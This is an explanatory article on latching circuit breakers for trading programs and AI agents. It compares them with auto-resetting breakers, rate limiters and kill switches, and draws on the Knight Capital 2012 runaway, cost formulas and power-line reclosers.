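# Latching circuit breakers for automated trading and AI agents: when a trip should stay tripped until someone restarts the system

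## What a latching circuit breaker is

In software, a latching circuit breaker is an automatic control that stops a system from acting when a measured quantity crosses a limit, and keeps it stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. Some other circuit breakers restart the system automatically after a wait. Trading firms and exchanges use circuit breakers on programs that send orders to a market. Developers can also put them on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending messages or running other software.

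Stock exchanges also use the term "circuit breaker" for trading halts that stop a whole market rather than one firm's system. A training method for language models is also called "circuit breakers", but it is different from the breakers described here.

### One faulty program under three controls

Suppose a trading firm runs a program to buy 100 shares. The program should send one order and wait for the exchange to confirm it. A fault makes it miss the confirmation, so it keeps sending the same order, 20 times a second. This is a runaway, a system with an internal fault that makes it repeat an action far beyond what anyone intended. If nothing stops the program, it sends 12,000 orders in ten minutes, enough to buy 1.2 million shares.

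The firm could place a rate limiter between the program and the exchange, which would let orders through up to a set rate and delay or refuse the excess. At a limit of ten orders a second, 6,000 orders reach the exchange in ten minutes, and they keep coming for as long as the program runs. If the limiter delays the excess instead of refusing it, another 6,000 orders are by then waiting in a queue. If someone shuts the program down then, those orders will keep reaching the market for ten more minutes unless that person also empties the queue.

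A breaker with an automatic reset lets far fewer orders through. Suppose it stops the program at the tenth order within one second and restarts it a minute later. The first ten orders pass in about half a second, and then nothing passes for a minute. But the program is still faulty when it restarts, so ten more orders go out before the breaker stops it again. At that rate, about 100 orders go out in ten minutes and about 600 in an hour.

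A latching breaker with the same limit also lets through the first ten orders, for 1,000 shares, but then blocks all further orders until someone resets it.

### Trips, latches and rearming

A breaker trips when it crosses its limit and stops the system. The latch is both the breaker's property of staying tripped until someone acts and the stored record that keeps it tripped. Rearming a latched breaker means returning it to service by a deliberate, authorised act, which trading rules require in some cases. An automatic reset returns the breaker to service without such an act, after a set time or a passed test. The cool-off is the fixed wait before an automatic reset, which was one minute in the invented case.

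Breakers also differ in what they measure. A frequency trip happens when there are too many actions in a period, such as orders, executions, messages or an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software). A level trip happens when a quantity such as loss, position or spending gets too large.

Cboe (2026), an exchange operator, offers firms trading options an execution limit that works as a latching frequency trip. If a firm sets the limit at ten executions per second, the tenth execution within one second trips the breaker. The exchange then cancels the firm's resting orders and rejects new ones until the firm resets the limit. Cboe also offers a limit on total executions with no time window, so a firm can stop after, for instance, 10,000 executions and review conditions before resuming. This limit also counts executions, but it is closer to a level trip because a firm can't avoid it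 by trading more slowly.

The way a firm resets these limits shows why the definition of rearming includes the word "deliberate". After a trip on a single underlying security, the firm sends either an order with a special tag or a dedicated reset message. A person may decide to send it, but a program could also send it after every trip, which would effectively turn the latch into an automatic reset with a very short cool-off. For trips that cover all of a firm's trading under one identifier, Cboe by default refuses resets sent this way, and the firm has to contact the exchange's trade desk.

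### Rate limiters and kill switches

Order throttles limit how fast trading software can send orders, and they differ mainly in how they handle orders over the limit. Software AG's *Throttle* describes one that sits between trading software and a Reuters trading service. If the limit is 15 orders in five seconds and a program sends all 15 in the first second, the throttle passes nothing for the remaining four. It queues further orders until the next window, unless the firm has set it to reject them.

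Euronext's *Optiq OEG Throttling Mechanism* (2019) describes how an exchange uses tokens to limit message rates. Each message uses one token. A connection with a rate of 100 messages a second starts with 100 tokens and gains one every hundredth of a second, up to that maximum. When members log on, they choose whether the exchange will queue or reject messages sent after their tokens run out. The queue holds five times the rate, here 500 messages, and the exchange rejects any that arrive when it is full. A runaway program on this connection would have many messages rejected, but about 100 a second would still get through.

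NYSE (2025) specifies a rate limiter, a latching breaker and a kill switch for one trading platform. The rate limiter, called the Order Rate Threshold, counts new orders, modifications and replacements over a rolling window of between half a second and 30 seconds. When the count reaches the limit, the exchange rejects further orders until the count drops below it. Because rejected orders also count, a runaway program that keeps sending orders at the same rate may get few accepted, and the rate limiter can look much like a latching breaker for a while. Once the program slows down, the exchange accepts its orders again, even if nobody has checked the program. NYSE has a separate limit for orders that repeat the same symbol, price and quantity, which is the fault in the invented case, and that limit also lifts automatically.

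The latching breaker on the same platform covers options. It can count a firm's executions in one underlying security over a window from a tenth of a second to five minutes. The firm chooses whether a breach triggers only a notification, a block on new orders, or a block plus cancellation of most resting orders. A notification alone doesn't stop any orders, so it doesn't act as a breaker. With either block, the exchange accepts no new orders from the firm in that security until the firm submits an approval for reinstatement.

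A kill switch is a stop triggered by a person rather than a measurement. NYSE gives authorised users a command that blocks new orders, and only the firm that issued the command can lift the block. On Cboe's futures exchange, a firm can cancel its open orders and stop new ones through a web portal, and only that firm or the trade desk can reset the switch. Both switches latch, but unlike a latching breaker, they depend on somebody noticing the problem first. If that took two minutes in the invented case, the program would have sent 2,400 orders, compared with ten under the breaker.

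Some controls are harder to classify. Interactive Brokers' *Pacing Behavior* describes a limiter that either slows or rejects excess requests to the broker's software. In the rejecting mode, a program that breaks the limit three times loses its connection. This stops the program, but only briefly if it can reconnect by itself.

### The breaker as a state machine

Programmers usually describe a breaker as a state machine, which is a short list of states with rules for which events move the breaker between them. The state names come from electricity and can be confusing at first. Requests pass when the breaker is closed, because the circuit is complete, and are blocked when it is open.

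Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern for calls that one program makes to another over a network. Such calls can fail or hang, and a program with many calls waiting on a dead service can run out of resources itself. The breaker in Fowler's example opens after five failures in a row, and from then on it returns an error immediately instead of making the call. In the first version, nothing inside the breaker closes it again, so it needs what Fowler calls "an external intervention". Fowler considers this reasonable for the electrical breakers in a building, but for software adds a second version that waits for a set time and then tries the call again.

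That second version needs a third state, half-open, in which the breaker lets one action through after a cool-off to test whether normal service can resume. This action is called a trial request. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* allows a limited number of trial requests and closes the breaker only after a specified number have succeeded in a row. The limit also protects a recovering service from a sudden flood of work. The cool-off can lengthen from a few seconds to a few minutes if the trouble persists.

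**The usual software breaker, with automatic reset**

| State | Event | What the breaker does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | A request arrives | Makes the call and counts any failure | Closed |
| Closed | Failures within the period reach the limit | Starts the cool-off timer | Open |
| Open | A request arrives | Returns an error at once, without making the call | Open |
| Open | The cool-off ends | Prepares to let trial requests through | Half-open |
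| Half-open | Enough trial requests succeed | Clears the failure count | Closed |
| Half-open | A trial request fails | Restarts the cool-off timer | Open |

**A latching breaker on a frequency trip**

| State | Event | What the breaker does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The system attempts an action | Lets it through and counts it | Closed |
| Closed | Actions within the period reach the limit | Stores the latch and alerts someone | Open |
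| Open | The system attempts an action | Refuses it | Open |
| Open | Time passes and the count falls to zero | Nothing | Open |
| Open | The program or the machine restarts | Reads the stored latch | Open |
| Open | An authorised person rearms the breaker | Clears the latch and records who cleared it | Closed |

The latching version has no timed path out of the open state, so it does not need a half-open state. Its frequency trip counts all actions, successful or not, whereas the usual software breaker counts failed calls to detect trouble in the service being called. In the invented case, the exchange accepts every duplicate order, so no call fails and a breaker that counted only failures would stay closed.

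A breaker is latching only if it stays tripped until someone resets it. Adding a manual reset button doesn't make it latching if the breaker can also return to service on its own. Microsoft recommends such a button where recovery times vary a great deal, so that an administrator can close the breaker before the timer runs out, but the timer still runs out if the administrator does nothing. Some lockouts on Cboe's C1 exchange also clear without anyone resetting them. Scheduled reloads of the risk settings clear any lockout that arose under a firm's default rule for all securities, while lockouts under rules for a named security or for the whole firm survive unless the rule itself has changed. A firm that relied on the default rule might well mistake a cool-off of some hours for a latch.

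Designers can also combine the two behaviours. A two-stage breaker resets automatically after isolated trips and latches after repeated ones.

### Where the hand-reset latch comes from

The latch comes from electrical protection and machine safety. A lockout relay (device number 86) trips several breakers at once, and *Auxiliary and lockout 86 relays* explains that someone must intentionally reset it before normal operation resumes. A relay manual hosted by the parts distributor Mouser says the unit "will stay locked-out in the TRIP position until manually reset". According to *Lockout Relay Component Failure Causes Misoperation and Reportable Event* (2020), a notice from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, the purpose is to keep equipment out of service long enough for people to inspect it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Motor Circuit Protection*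 forbids devices that interrupt a fault in a high-voltage motor circuit from reclosing automatically after a trip, but it lets overload sensors reset themselves under conditions meant to keep a restarting motor from endangering people. Under the European Union's machinery rules, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit restarting, though a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention where this creates no hazard. Manual resets are most burdensome after a false trip, which occurs when nothing is wrong. NERC describes a lockout relay that tripped because of a faulty circuit board in its illuminated nameplate and took two 345-kilovolt lines and a transformer out of service. A crew had to go to the substation, and the investigation and repairs took about eight hours.

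## Why a quiet counter does not show that it is safe to restart

A frequency trip happens when the system acts too often, and it stops the system from acting. Once the counting period has passed, the count is therefore zero even if the fault is still there. A breaker that resets because the count is low, or because a minute has passed, restarts the system without any evidence about what caused the trip.

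In the invented case, the count stands at zero a second after the trip, but the program still misses every confirmation.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds of a fault after the counter goes quiet = odds before × P(quiet counter if the fault remains) / P(quiet counter if the fault has gone)

While the breaker blocks every action, the counter is certain to go quiet whether or not a real fault caused the trip. A quiet counter therefore doesn't change the odds of a fault. If half of a firm's past trips came from real faults, the chance of a fault is one half when the breaker trips and still one half when the counter reads zero.

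Electric motors have a similar problem. An overload relay cuts the power when a motor draws too much current. According to Sprecher + Schuh's *Theory And Operation Of Overload Protection Used In CEP7(S) Overload Relays*, the relay can usually close again after two to three minutes, and in automatic mode it does so by itself. The wait lets the motor cool, which removes a real danger in a way that a falling order count does not, but the motor may still be connected to the jammed pump that overloaded it.

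### What a trial request can test

A trial request is a good way to get the missing evidence when the trouble is in a remote service. Calls to a dead service fail, so a successful trial suggests the service is back. Someone or something may also have repaired the service while the breaker was open. Microsoft gives restarting a failed component and repairing a network connection as examples of the outside work that recovery depends on. Some services also offer a health check, which the breaker can query without risking a real request.

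In a runaway, each action may succeed. If the trial request is one more duplicate order, the exchange accepts it and the breaker closes. The harm comes from the number of orders, and one successful order doesn't show how many more will follow. The trial also adds slightly to the harm. If the breaker trips at N actions and requires k successful trials before it closes, each restart can release N + k actions instead of N.

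AI agents can have the same kind of fault. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 manually confirmed faults in agent code that could keep an agent looping indefinitely. Of these, 47 involved retries, tool calls or conversations between agents with no upper limit. In one, a planning program asks a language model for a plan and repeats the request until it can read the answer, discarding the error each time. Each request can still succeed in the sense that the model returns text and the provider charges for it. If a breaker sent one trial request, that request would succeed too, and the model would appear to be working normally.

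To test for a runaway, the breaker would have to let the system run for a while and check whether it sends too much again. A designer could reduce the damage by setting a lower limit after a restart, such as two orders a second instead of ten. If the breaker trips again at once, the fault is very probably still there. If it doesn't trip, the fault may still be there, because some faults occur only after a particular input, which may not have arrived yet.

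### An automatic reset turns the breaker into a rate limiter

Suppose a runaway sends r actions a second. The breaker trips at N actions, waits for a cool-off of C seconds, and starts counting again from zero. Each cycle then consists of N/r seconds of sending and C seconds of waiting, and it lets N actions through. The long-run rate is

N / (N/r + C)

In the invented case, N is 10, r is 20 a second and C is 60 seconds. The rate is 10/60.5 orders a second, which is about one order every six seconds, or about the 600 an hour mentioned earlier.

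However fast the runaway, this rate can't exceed N/C, so the breaker now acts as a rate limiter that lets actions through in bursts. If the limit is ten orders, a fault can send ten every minute until someone notices, though the designer may have thought it could send only ten in total.

A short cool-off gives little protection. When the cool-off C equals N/r, the time that one burst takes, the breaker only halves the rate of the runaway. A cool-off this short is less likely in a fast system, because its bursts are brief. But figures from a real runaway show that a limit of 1,000 actions with a one-second cool-off can still let through a large share of the traffic.

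### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its order-routing software ran out of control. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay a $12 million penalty.

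Knight's router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter of the shares traded for each parent order to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

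In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE programme for retail customers. Knight meant to replace Power Peg with new code, which reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. On the eighth server, any order with the flag would now start Power Peg.

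From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

After the open, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received, no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions, or nearly 19,000 each, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back in the other 74.

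Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the open, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. The router kept sending orders while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders now started it there too. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15.

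The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router in response to "its own aberrant activity", and that the router itself lacked adequate controls. Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, disputes the point about the router. Varma considers the untested 2005 change the biggest failure, and argues that code called only by other code would not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a customer's password at every step. That is a fair objection to checking incoming orders twice, but Knight's fault arose inside the router, after the earlier checks. A control there had to measure the router's output to catch it.

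### The formula applied to Knight

Knight's system made four million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second, and lost $460 million, or about $115 per execution. A breaker set to trip at 1,000 executions would have tripped after about 0.7 seconds. The table shows what would have happened next under different reset rules if the fault had stayed in place for the full 45 minutes.

| Control | Bursts | Executions | Loss at $115 each |
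|---|---|---|---|
| No breaker | None, continuous trading | 4 million | $460 million |
| Latch | 1 | 1,000 | $115,000 |
| Automatic reset, 60-second cool-off | 45 | 45,000 | $5.2 million |
| Automatic reset, 1-second cool-off | About 1,610 | About 1.6 million | $185 million |
| Automatic reset, cool-off doubling from 60 seconds | 6 | 6,000 | $690,000 |

With the one-second cool-off, the router would have traded for 0.7 seconds in every 1.7, so about 40% of the executions would still have gone through. Doubling the cool-off after each trip would let far fewer through, but the breaker would then have to record earlier trips, which makes it similar to a two-stage breaker.

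The loss column assumes that losses grow in proportion to executions, which is only roughly true. Some of Knight's losses probably grew that way. Eric Hunsader of the trading research firm Nanex, quoted in Martens (2012), found that almost all the trades in some charts alternated between buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one. In one stock, this lost about 15 cents on each pair of trades, 40 times a second. Knight's executions that day averaged about 100 shares, so if the 15 cents is a loss per share, the loss was about $7.50 per execution. Unless that stock was unusual, most of the $115 lost per execution had other causes.

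Much of the loss seems to have come from Knight's own effect on prices. Its buying pushed many shares up, and it appears to have lost money when it had to sell them again at lower prices (Popper 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight's executions made up more than half of the trading volume. Fortune describes how other firms' trading programs also joined in. After trading out of the whole position, Knight put the loss at about $440 million in a statement reprinted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). It later reported $457.6 million in its third-quarter results.

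A single burst of 1,000 executions spread over many stocks would hardly have moved prices that much, so a latch would probably have kept the loss well below $115,000. A 60-second cool-off would also have given prices some time to recover between bursts. The dollar figures for the breakers are therefore more likely too high than too low. The execution counts don't depend on this assumption, and the 60-second cool-off lets through 45 times as many executions as the latch.

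The table also assumes that the router runs for 45 minutes in every case, which could be too long or too short. Any breaker that sends an alert when it trips might have led staff to shut the router down sooner. But 16 executions a second are much harder to notice than 1,480, and a firm that missed 97 e-mails might have missed repeated trips too.

A latch would also have made the failed repair much less harmful. The technology team worked on the router while it was trading, so when they mistakenly removed the good code, the router immediately sent more unwanted orders. If the router had been latched, the mistake would have done no harm until someone rearmed the breaker, and then there would have been another 1,000 executions before the breaker tripped again.

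### Causes that clear during the stop

The argument for a latch depends on the cause remaining after the output stops. Some causes go away during a stop, and in those cases an automatic reset can be safe.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in the E-mini, a stock-index future. The official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure partly eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

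This halt applied to a whole market, unlike a breaker on one firm's program. Such a short stop could work because the problem was a shortage of buyers, who were outside the halted system and could return during the pause. Knight's router was missing a counter, and no comparable outsider was going to restore it.

Cutting a system's output can also remove the cause directly. In a retry storm, an overloaded server answers too slowly, so its clients resend their requests and keep it overloaded. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received 9.5. Clients that got no answer within nine seconds tried again, up to three times. After a temporary surge to 20 requests a second, the queue stayed full for at least ten minutes, even though new requests had returned to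 their normal rate. When they reduced the arrival rate to eight a second, the queue drained quickly.

A frequency trip on those clients would give the server time to catch up. At ten requests a second, it would clear a queue of 100 in about ten seconds. An automatic reset would then have a good chance of working, unless the clients saved up their retries and sent them all at the end of the cool-off.

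However, the weakness that allowed the storm would still be there. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, distinguish a self-sustaining failure from the structural fault that makes it possible. Restarting the system or cutting off communication can end the failure, but the next surge may set it off again. In their example, clients retry at fixed intervals and the server treats retries like new requests. Making clients wait longer after each retry removes the failure, and serving new requests first can too. A breaker that resets automatically may get a service through each storm while nobody makes either change.

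Past trips can show how often causes clear by themselves. If 90 of a firm's last 100 trips came from brief surges that ended within a minute, a one-minute cool-off has about a 90% chance of ending in a safe restart. The quiet counter adds nothing to that estimate, which comes from the firm's records, and it doesn't help with the other ten trips, where the long-run rate formula applies. Power Peg had been defective for seven years, so no practical cool-off would have outlasted the fault.

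### Evidence from outside the blocked output

A breaker can get some evidence of whether a runaway has stopped by continuing to count the actions it refuses. NYSE's order limit, for example, counts rejected orders. If the program in the invented case is still sending 20 orders a second after the breaker trips, the runaway is continuing and the breaker should stay tripped.

A low count of attempts is much weaker evidence. The program may have crashed, or may be waiting for a reply to an order that the breaker refused. It may also have run out of the inputs that trigger the fault. If the breaker stops the program itself rather than just its orders, there will be no attempts to count, so the count is again no evidence about the cause.

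Comparing what goes into a system with what comes out is more informative than a quiet counter. The SEC said Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. If 1,000 customer orders arrive in a rush and 1,000 matching orders go out, a frequency trip is probably false, so a breaker could reasonably reset. If one customer order leads to thousands of executions after it is complete, something is wrong with the router.

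The comparison only helps if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. Power Peg's share counter could not have shown that Power Peg was sending too many orders, because the fault was that the counter had been moved. A record from the exchange or a separate order system would be a better basis for deciding whether to reset.

Even good evidence about one trip may not cover the whole system. At Knight, an order that went through one of the seven correctly updated servers would have matched its parent order. To find the fault, an automatic test would have had to send a flagged order through the eighth server, and nobody at Knight knew that server was different.

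### Why level trips are different

A level trip usually leaves evidence. If a breaker stops a program for buying too many shares, the firm still holds the shares. A breaker that checks the position before restarting will stay tripped until someone brings the position back within the limit.

Knight had a limit of this kind, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, and the unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown evenly over the 4 million executions, the account would have passed its limit after about 1,200 of them, in less than a second. An automatic stop linked to that limit could have stopped the orders nearly as early as the imagined breaker at 1,000 executions. The position would have remained over the limit after the stop.

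Knight had automatic shutdowns tied to profit-and-loss limits, but only for certain strategies in one trading group. For the rest, it relied on people watching a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and it gave inaccurate reports on the day of the runaway. A level trip that used the same delayed figures would have stopped the router late.

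Some runaways barely change the level. In the alternating trades that Hunsader described, each sale cancels the purchase before it, so the position stays close to zero while losses mount. A position limit would miss these trades, but a loss limit or a frequency trip could catch them.

A level can also return to normal while the fault remains. Someone may sell the unwanted shares before anyone has repaired the program, or a change in market prices may shrink a loss. With a daily loss or spending limit, the running total goes back to zero at the start of each day. If the breaker resets then too, a faulty program can lose or spend the full amount again every day, just as a runaway under a frequency trip can send another N actions after every cool-off.

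## When automatic recovery is the better choice

A latch stops a faulty system from releasing burst after burst, but it also keeps a healthy system idle until someone rearms it. If most trips are false or caused by brief problems, most of that idle time is wasted.

People can also take a long time to respond. An automatic reset can restart a system within a minute at night, while the person on call has to wake up, log in and work out what happened. False trips can take especially long because there is no fault to find. Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, describe a failing cable fitting on a power line that produced 79 brief surges of current over six and a half months. Every surge ended by itself, but three cut off 1,900 customers while a breaker on the line was on a very sensitive setting that blocks automatic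 reset. In one of those cases, the surge had ended before the breaker opened. The utility's procedures required a crew to patrol the line before restoring power, although there was nothing for the crew to find.

In trading, a stopped system can also leave other people without prices. Exchanges require market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, to keep publishing these offers, or quotes, in the options assigned to them. The options exchange NYSE Arca made clear in a rule filing that a breaker that stops a market maker doesn't lift that duty (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2014).

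### The break-even probability

Suppose a breaker has tripped and its first cool-off has just ended. Let p be the probability that the fault is still there, d the cost of keeping the system stopped for one more cool-off period, and L the loss from one more burst.

A latch costs d in every period, whether or not there is still a fault. An automatic reset costs nothing if the fault has gone, because the system goes back to work. If the fault remains, the system releases another burst, trips again and spends the rest of the period stopped, which costs L + d if the burst is short. The expected cost of the automatic reset is therefore p(L + d), and the latch is cheaper when

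d < p(L + d), or p > d / (d + L)

Two hypothetical systems each lose $2,000 for every minute they are stopped, and each has a one-minute cool-off. One is a trading program whose bursts each cost $115,000, the upper estimate for 1,000 executions at Knight. Its break-even is 2,000/117,000, or 1.7%, so a latch is cheaper if more than about one trip in 60 comes from a fault that outlasts the cool-off. The other is an online shop's order system, whose bursts send customers duplicate emails and each cost $100 to put right. Its break-even is 2,000/2,100, or 95%, so an automatic reset is cheaper unless nearly every trip comes from a fault that outlasts the cool-off.

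The time a person takes to arrive doesn't change the break-even, because each extra minute adds d to the cost of the latch and p(L + d) to the expected cost of the automatic reset. But a longer wait does increase the possible loss. Suppose p is 1% for the trading program and the only person who can rearm the breaker is eight hours away. The latch costs $960,000, while the automatic reset costs about $560,000 on average. That average combines a 99% chance of losing nothing with a 1% chance of losing about $56 million. A firm that couldn't survive such a loss should not let the breaker reset itself all night.

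### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats the fault as either gone for good or still present at full strength, and it assigns the same loss to every burst. In practice, L may rise with each restart as a firm's unwanted position grows and its orders push prices further, which favours the latch. Other faults, such as retry storms, fade during the stop, so p falls and a longer cool-off may be enough. A system with an intermittent fault may do hours of useful work between bursts, so the formula overstates the net loss from an automatic reset.

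The formula also assumes that the person who rearms the breaker has found and removed any fault. If someone always rearms it after ten minutes without looking, the latch works as an automatic reset with a ten-minute delay. Some power companies come close to this. The Electrical Safety Authority's *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review Best Practice* (2022) reports a survey that asked 11 utilities whether staff try to restore a line about a minute after automatic attempts have failed. Three said yes, one said no, and seven said it varies. A minute is too short for a crew to inspect the line, so staff who try then are still largely guessing that the fault has cleared.

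### One automatic restart before latching

Besides restarting every time or never restarting, a breaker can restart once and latch if it trips again. The table compares the expected costs when p is 10% and a person arrives and fixes any fault ten minutes after the first cool-off.

| Rule | Trading program (L = $115,000) | Online shop (L = $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Latch at once | $20,000 | $20,000 |
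| Restart once, then latch | $13,500 | $2,010 |
| Restart after every cool-off | $117,000 | $2,100 |

For the trading program, restarting once costs less than latching immediately, although restarting repeatedly costs far more. A restart that works saves ten minutes of downtime, and one that fails costs only one more burst. If D is the cost of waiting for a person, here $20,000, one more restart is worth trying as long as p is below D / (D + L). This threshold is 15% for the trading program and 99.5% for the shop.

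Each failed restart is also evidence of a lasting fault. Suppose a lasting fault always trips the breaker again at once, while a healthy system trips it again at once only one time in 50. By Bayes's rule, an immediate second trip multiplies the odds of a lasting fault by 50, raising p from 10% to 85%. The trading program should then latch. The shop should restart again, but if that restart fails, p reaches 99.6% and the shop should also latch.

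This calculation assumes that a healthy system's trips are independent. A volatile market that trips a breaker once may well trip it again a minute later, so a second trip is weaker evidence of a fault. A firm can check its records to see how often one harmless trip follows another.

### Power lines

Power companies have used two-stage breakers called reclosers for decades. A recloser opens when there is a fault on a power line, waits and then restores the current. Many faults are brief, such as a branch touching the wire, and are gone by the time the recloser closes. If the fault is still there, the recloser trips again. A common setting in North America allows four trips, after which the recloser locks out, the industry's term for latching.

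Some studies suggest that up to 90% of faults clear within three attempts, but Wischkaemper and colleagues warn that these studies are decades old. More recently, *Refinement of Recloser Operation and Safety Enhancement in Distribution Systems* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) analysed 5,258 faults from one year in South Korea.

| Attempt to restore power | Faults not yet cleared | Faults this attempt cleared | Share cleared |
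|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,258 | 3,858 | 73% |
| Second | 1,400 | 809 | 58% |
| Third | 591 | 85 | 14% |

The remaining 506 faults never cleared automatically. The chance that the next attempt would fail rose from 27% before the first attempt to about 86% before the third. The true failure rates for the later attempts are probably somewhat lower, because about 14% of the reclosers allowed fewer than three attempts.

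The benefit of the third attempt was also small. Kim, Kim and Kim estimated that the average household would lose power for 3.98 minutes with one attempt, 2.85 with two and 2.73 with three. But each failed attempt can create an electric arc that damages equipment or starts a fire. They describe how a spark from a recloser led to a large wildfire in Goseong in 2019.

The success of reclosing also depends on the type of fault. Reclosing cleared 96% of faults between a wire and the ground, but only 64% of short circuits between wires. From 2021 the Korean network made fewer attempts and locked out immediately for short circuits with very high currents. The success rate for ground faults averaged 83.2% over the next three years, compared with 85.3% in 2019. Kim, Kim and Kim consider this a small drop in exchange for fewer arcs, although the rate fell every year and reached 78.9% in 2023.

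A power company can also change the rule with the weather. In hot, dry and windy conditions, a fault on a line can start a disastrous fire, so L is much larger than usual while the cost of an outage is about the same. Some US utilities then switch their breakers to settings that trip faster and block automatic reclosing. PG&E, a Californian utility, has crews patrol the line before it restores power (*Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings*). Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) estimate in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* that these settings reduce a circuit's chance of starting a fire on a high-risk day by 82% (confidence interval 67% to 90%). The estimate is for the settings as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from blocking reclosing. The researchers also found that the settings prevented damage to buildings more cheaply than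 burying power lines or cutting back more vegetation, even after counting the cost of the extra outages.

The final lockout can also fail. Wischkaemper and colleagues recorded 12 cases in which reclosers kept tripping and closing dozens of times or more. One recloser did so 740 times, and six months later did so about 320 times in 22 minutes. They suspect a broken lockout mechanism in these older hydraulic devices. In most cases the utility didn't know, because such reclosers generally have no monitoring or communications. A two-stage breaker should therefore report every trip, including those it recovers from, and its owner should test that it latches.

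### Checking conditions before a reset

An automatic reset is safer if the breaker first measures whatever would make a restart dangerous. Before two parts of a power grid are reconnected, for example, their alternating voltages must be nearly in step. Engineers express the difference as an angle, and reconnecting at a large angle can damage equipment.

NERC's *Advantages and Disadvantages of EHV Automatic Reclosing* (2009) reports that four lines from the St. Lawrence power station tripped in the same second during the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada. One line reclosed without checking the phase angle across its open breaker, which was about 80 degrees. It tripped again instantly and disturbed the grid further. The other three lines stayed open because they had a check that blocked reclosing above 60 degrees.

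A check can also give the wrong result. Near Toledo, Ohio, a breaker on a 345-kilovolt line closed, apparently because the voltage on the far side had fallen to 68 kilovolts, low enough for the line there to register as dead. That side was still connected to Toledo's failing grid. Two seconds later another line tripped and the city lost power. Seven seconds after that, a different line reclosed automatically and restored Toledo's power for good, far sooner than an operator could have investigated the failed attempt.

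A trading firm could use the same approach by letting a program restart only after a separate system has matched the program's orders to customers' instructions. If the orders aren't matched within a set time, the breaker should latch rather than keep waiting. NERC warns that reclosers that wait indefinitely for acceptable conditions may close unpredictably.

### Market halts and software throttles

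Market-wide trading halts end at a time everyone knows in advance. Fidelity's *What are trading halts?* sets out the US rules. Exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20%, trading stops until the next trading day. A single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays outside a set range for 15 seconds.

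A fixed end time suits these halts because the missing buyers are outside the halted system, which is also why a five-second pause could work in the flash crash. A published reopening time lets buyers and sellers return together. The cause of the fall may outlast the halt, as it did in March 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 led to four market-wide halts. Prices can also jump when trading resumes. But the exchange can match orders correctly throughout, so reopening doesn't restart a malfunctioning system.

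Software throttles often lift automatically too. UiPath's *Instance throttling* describes how its business automation platform slows any workflow that performs too many activities in a short time. The workflow returns to full speed once its activity falls, usually within seconds or minutes. UiPath lists large batches, parallel tasks and frequent calls to other software as common causes, all of which can be legitimate. A throttle that lifts automatically only delays this work, while a latching one would require someone to approve each large batch.

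However, UiPath also lists tight loops, which repeat activities without any delay. If a fault makes a loop endless, the throttle only slows it down. The platform shows a warning while the throttle is active, but nobody has to respond. That is reasonable if the repeated activity is harmless and cheap, but not if each repetition sends a payment, because the loop will keep sending payments at a slower rate.

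### Two-stage breakers on options exchanges

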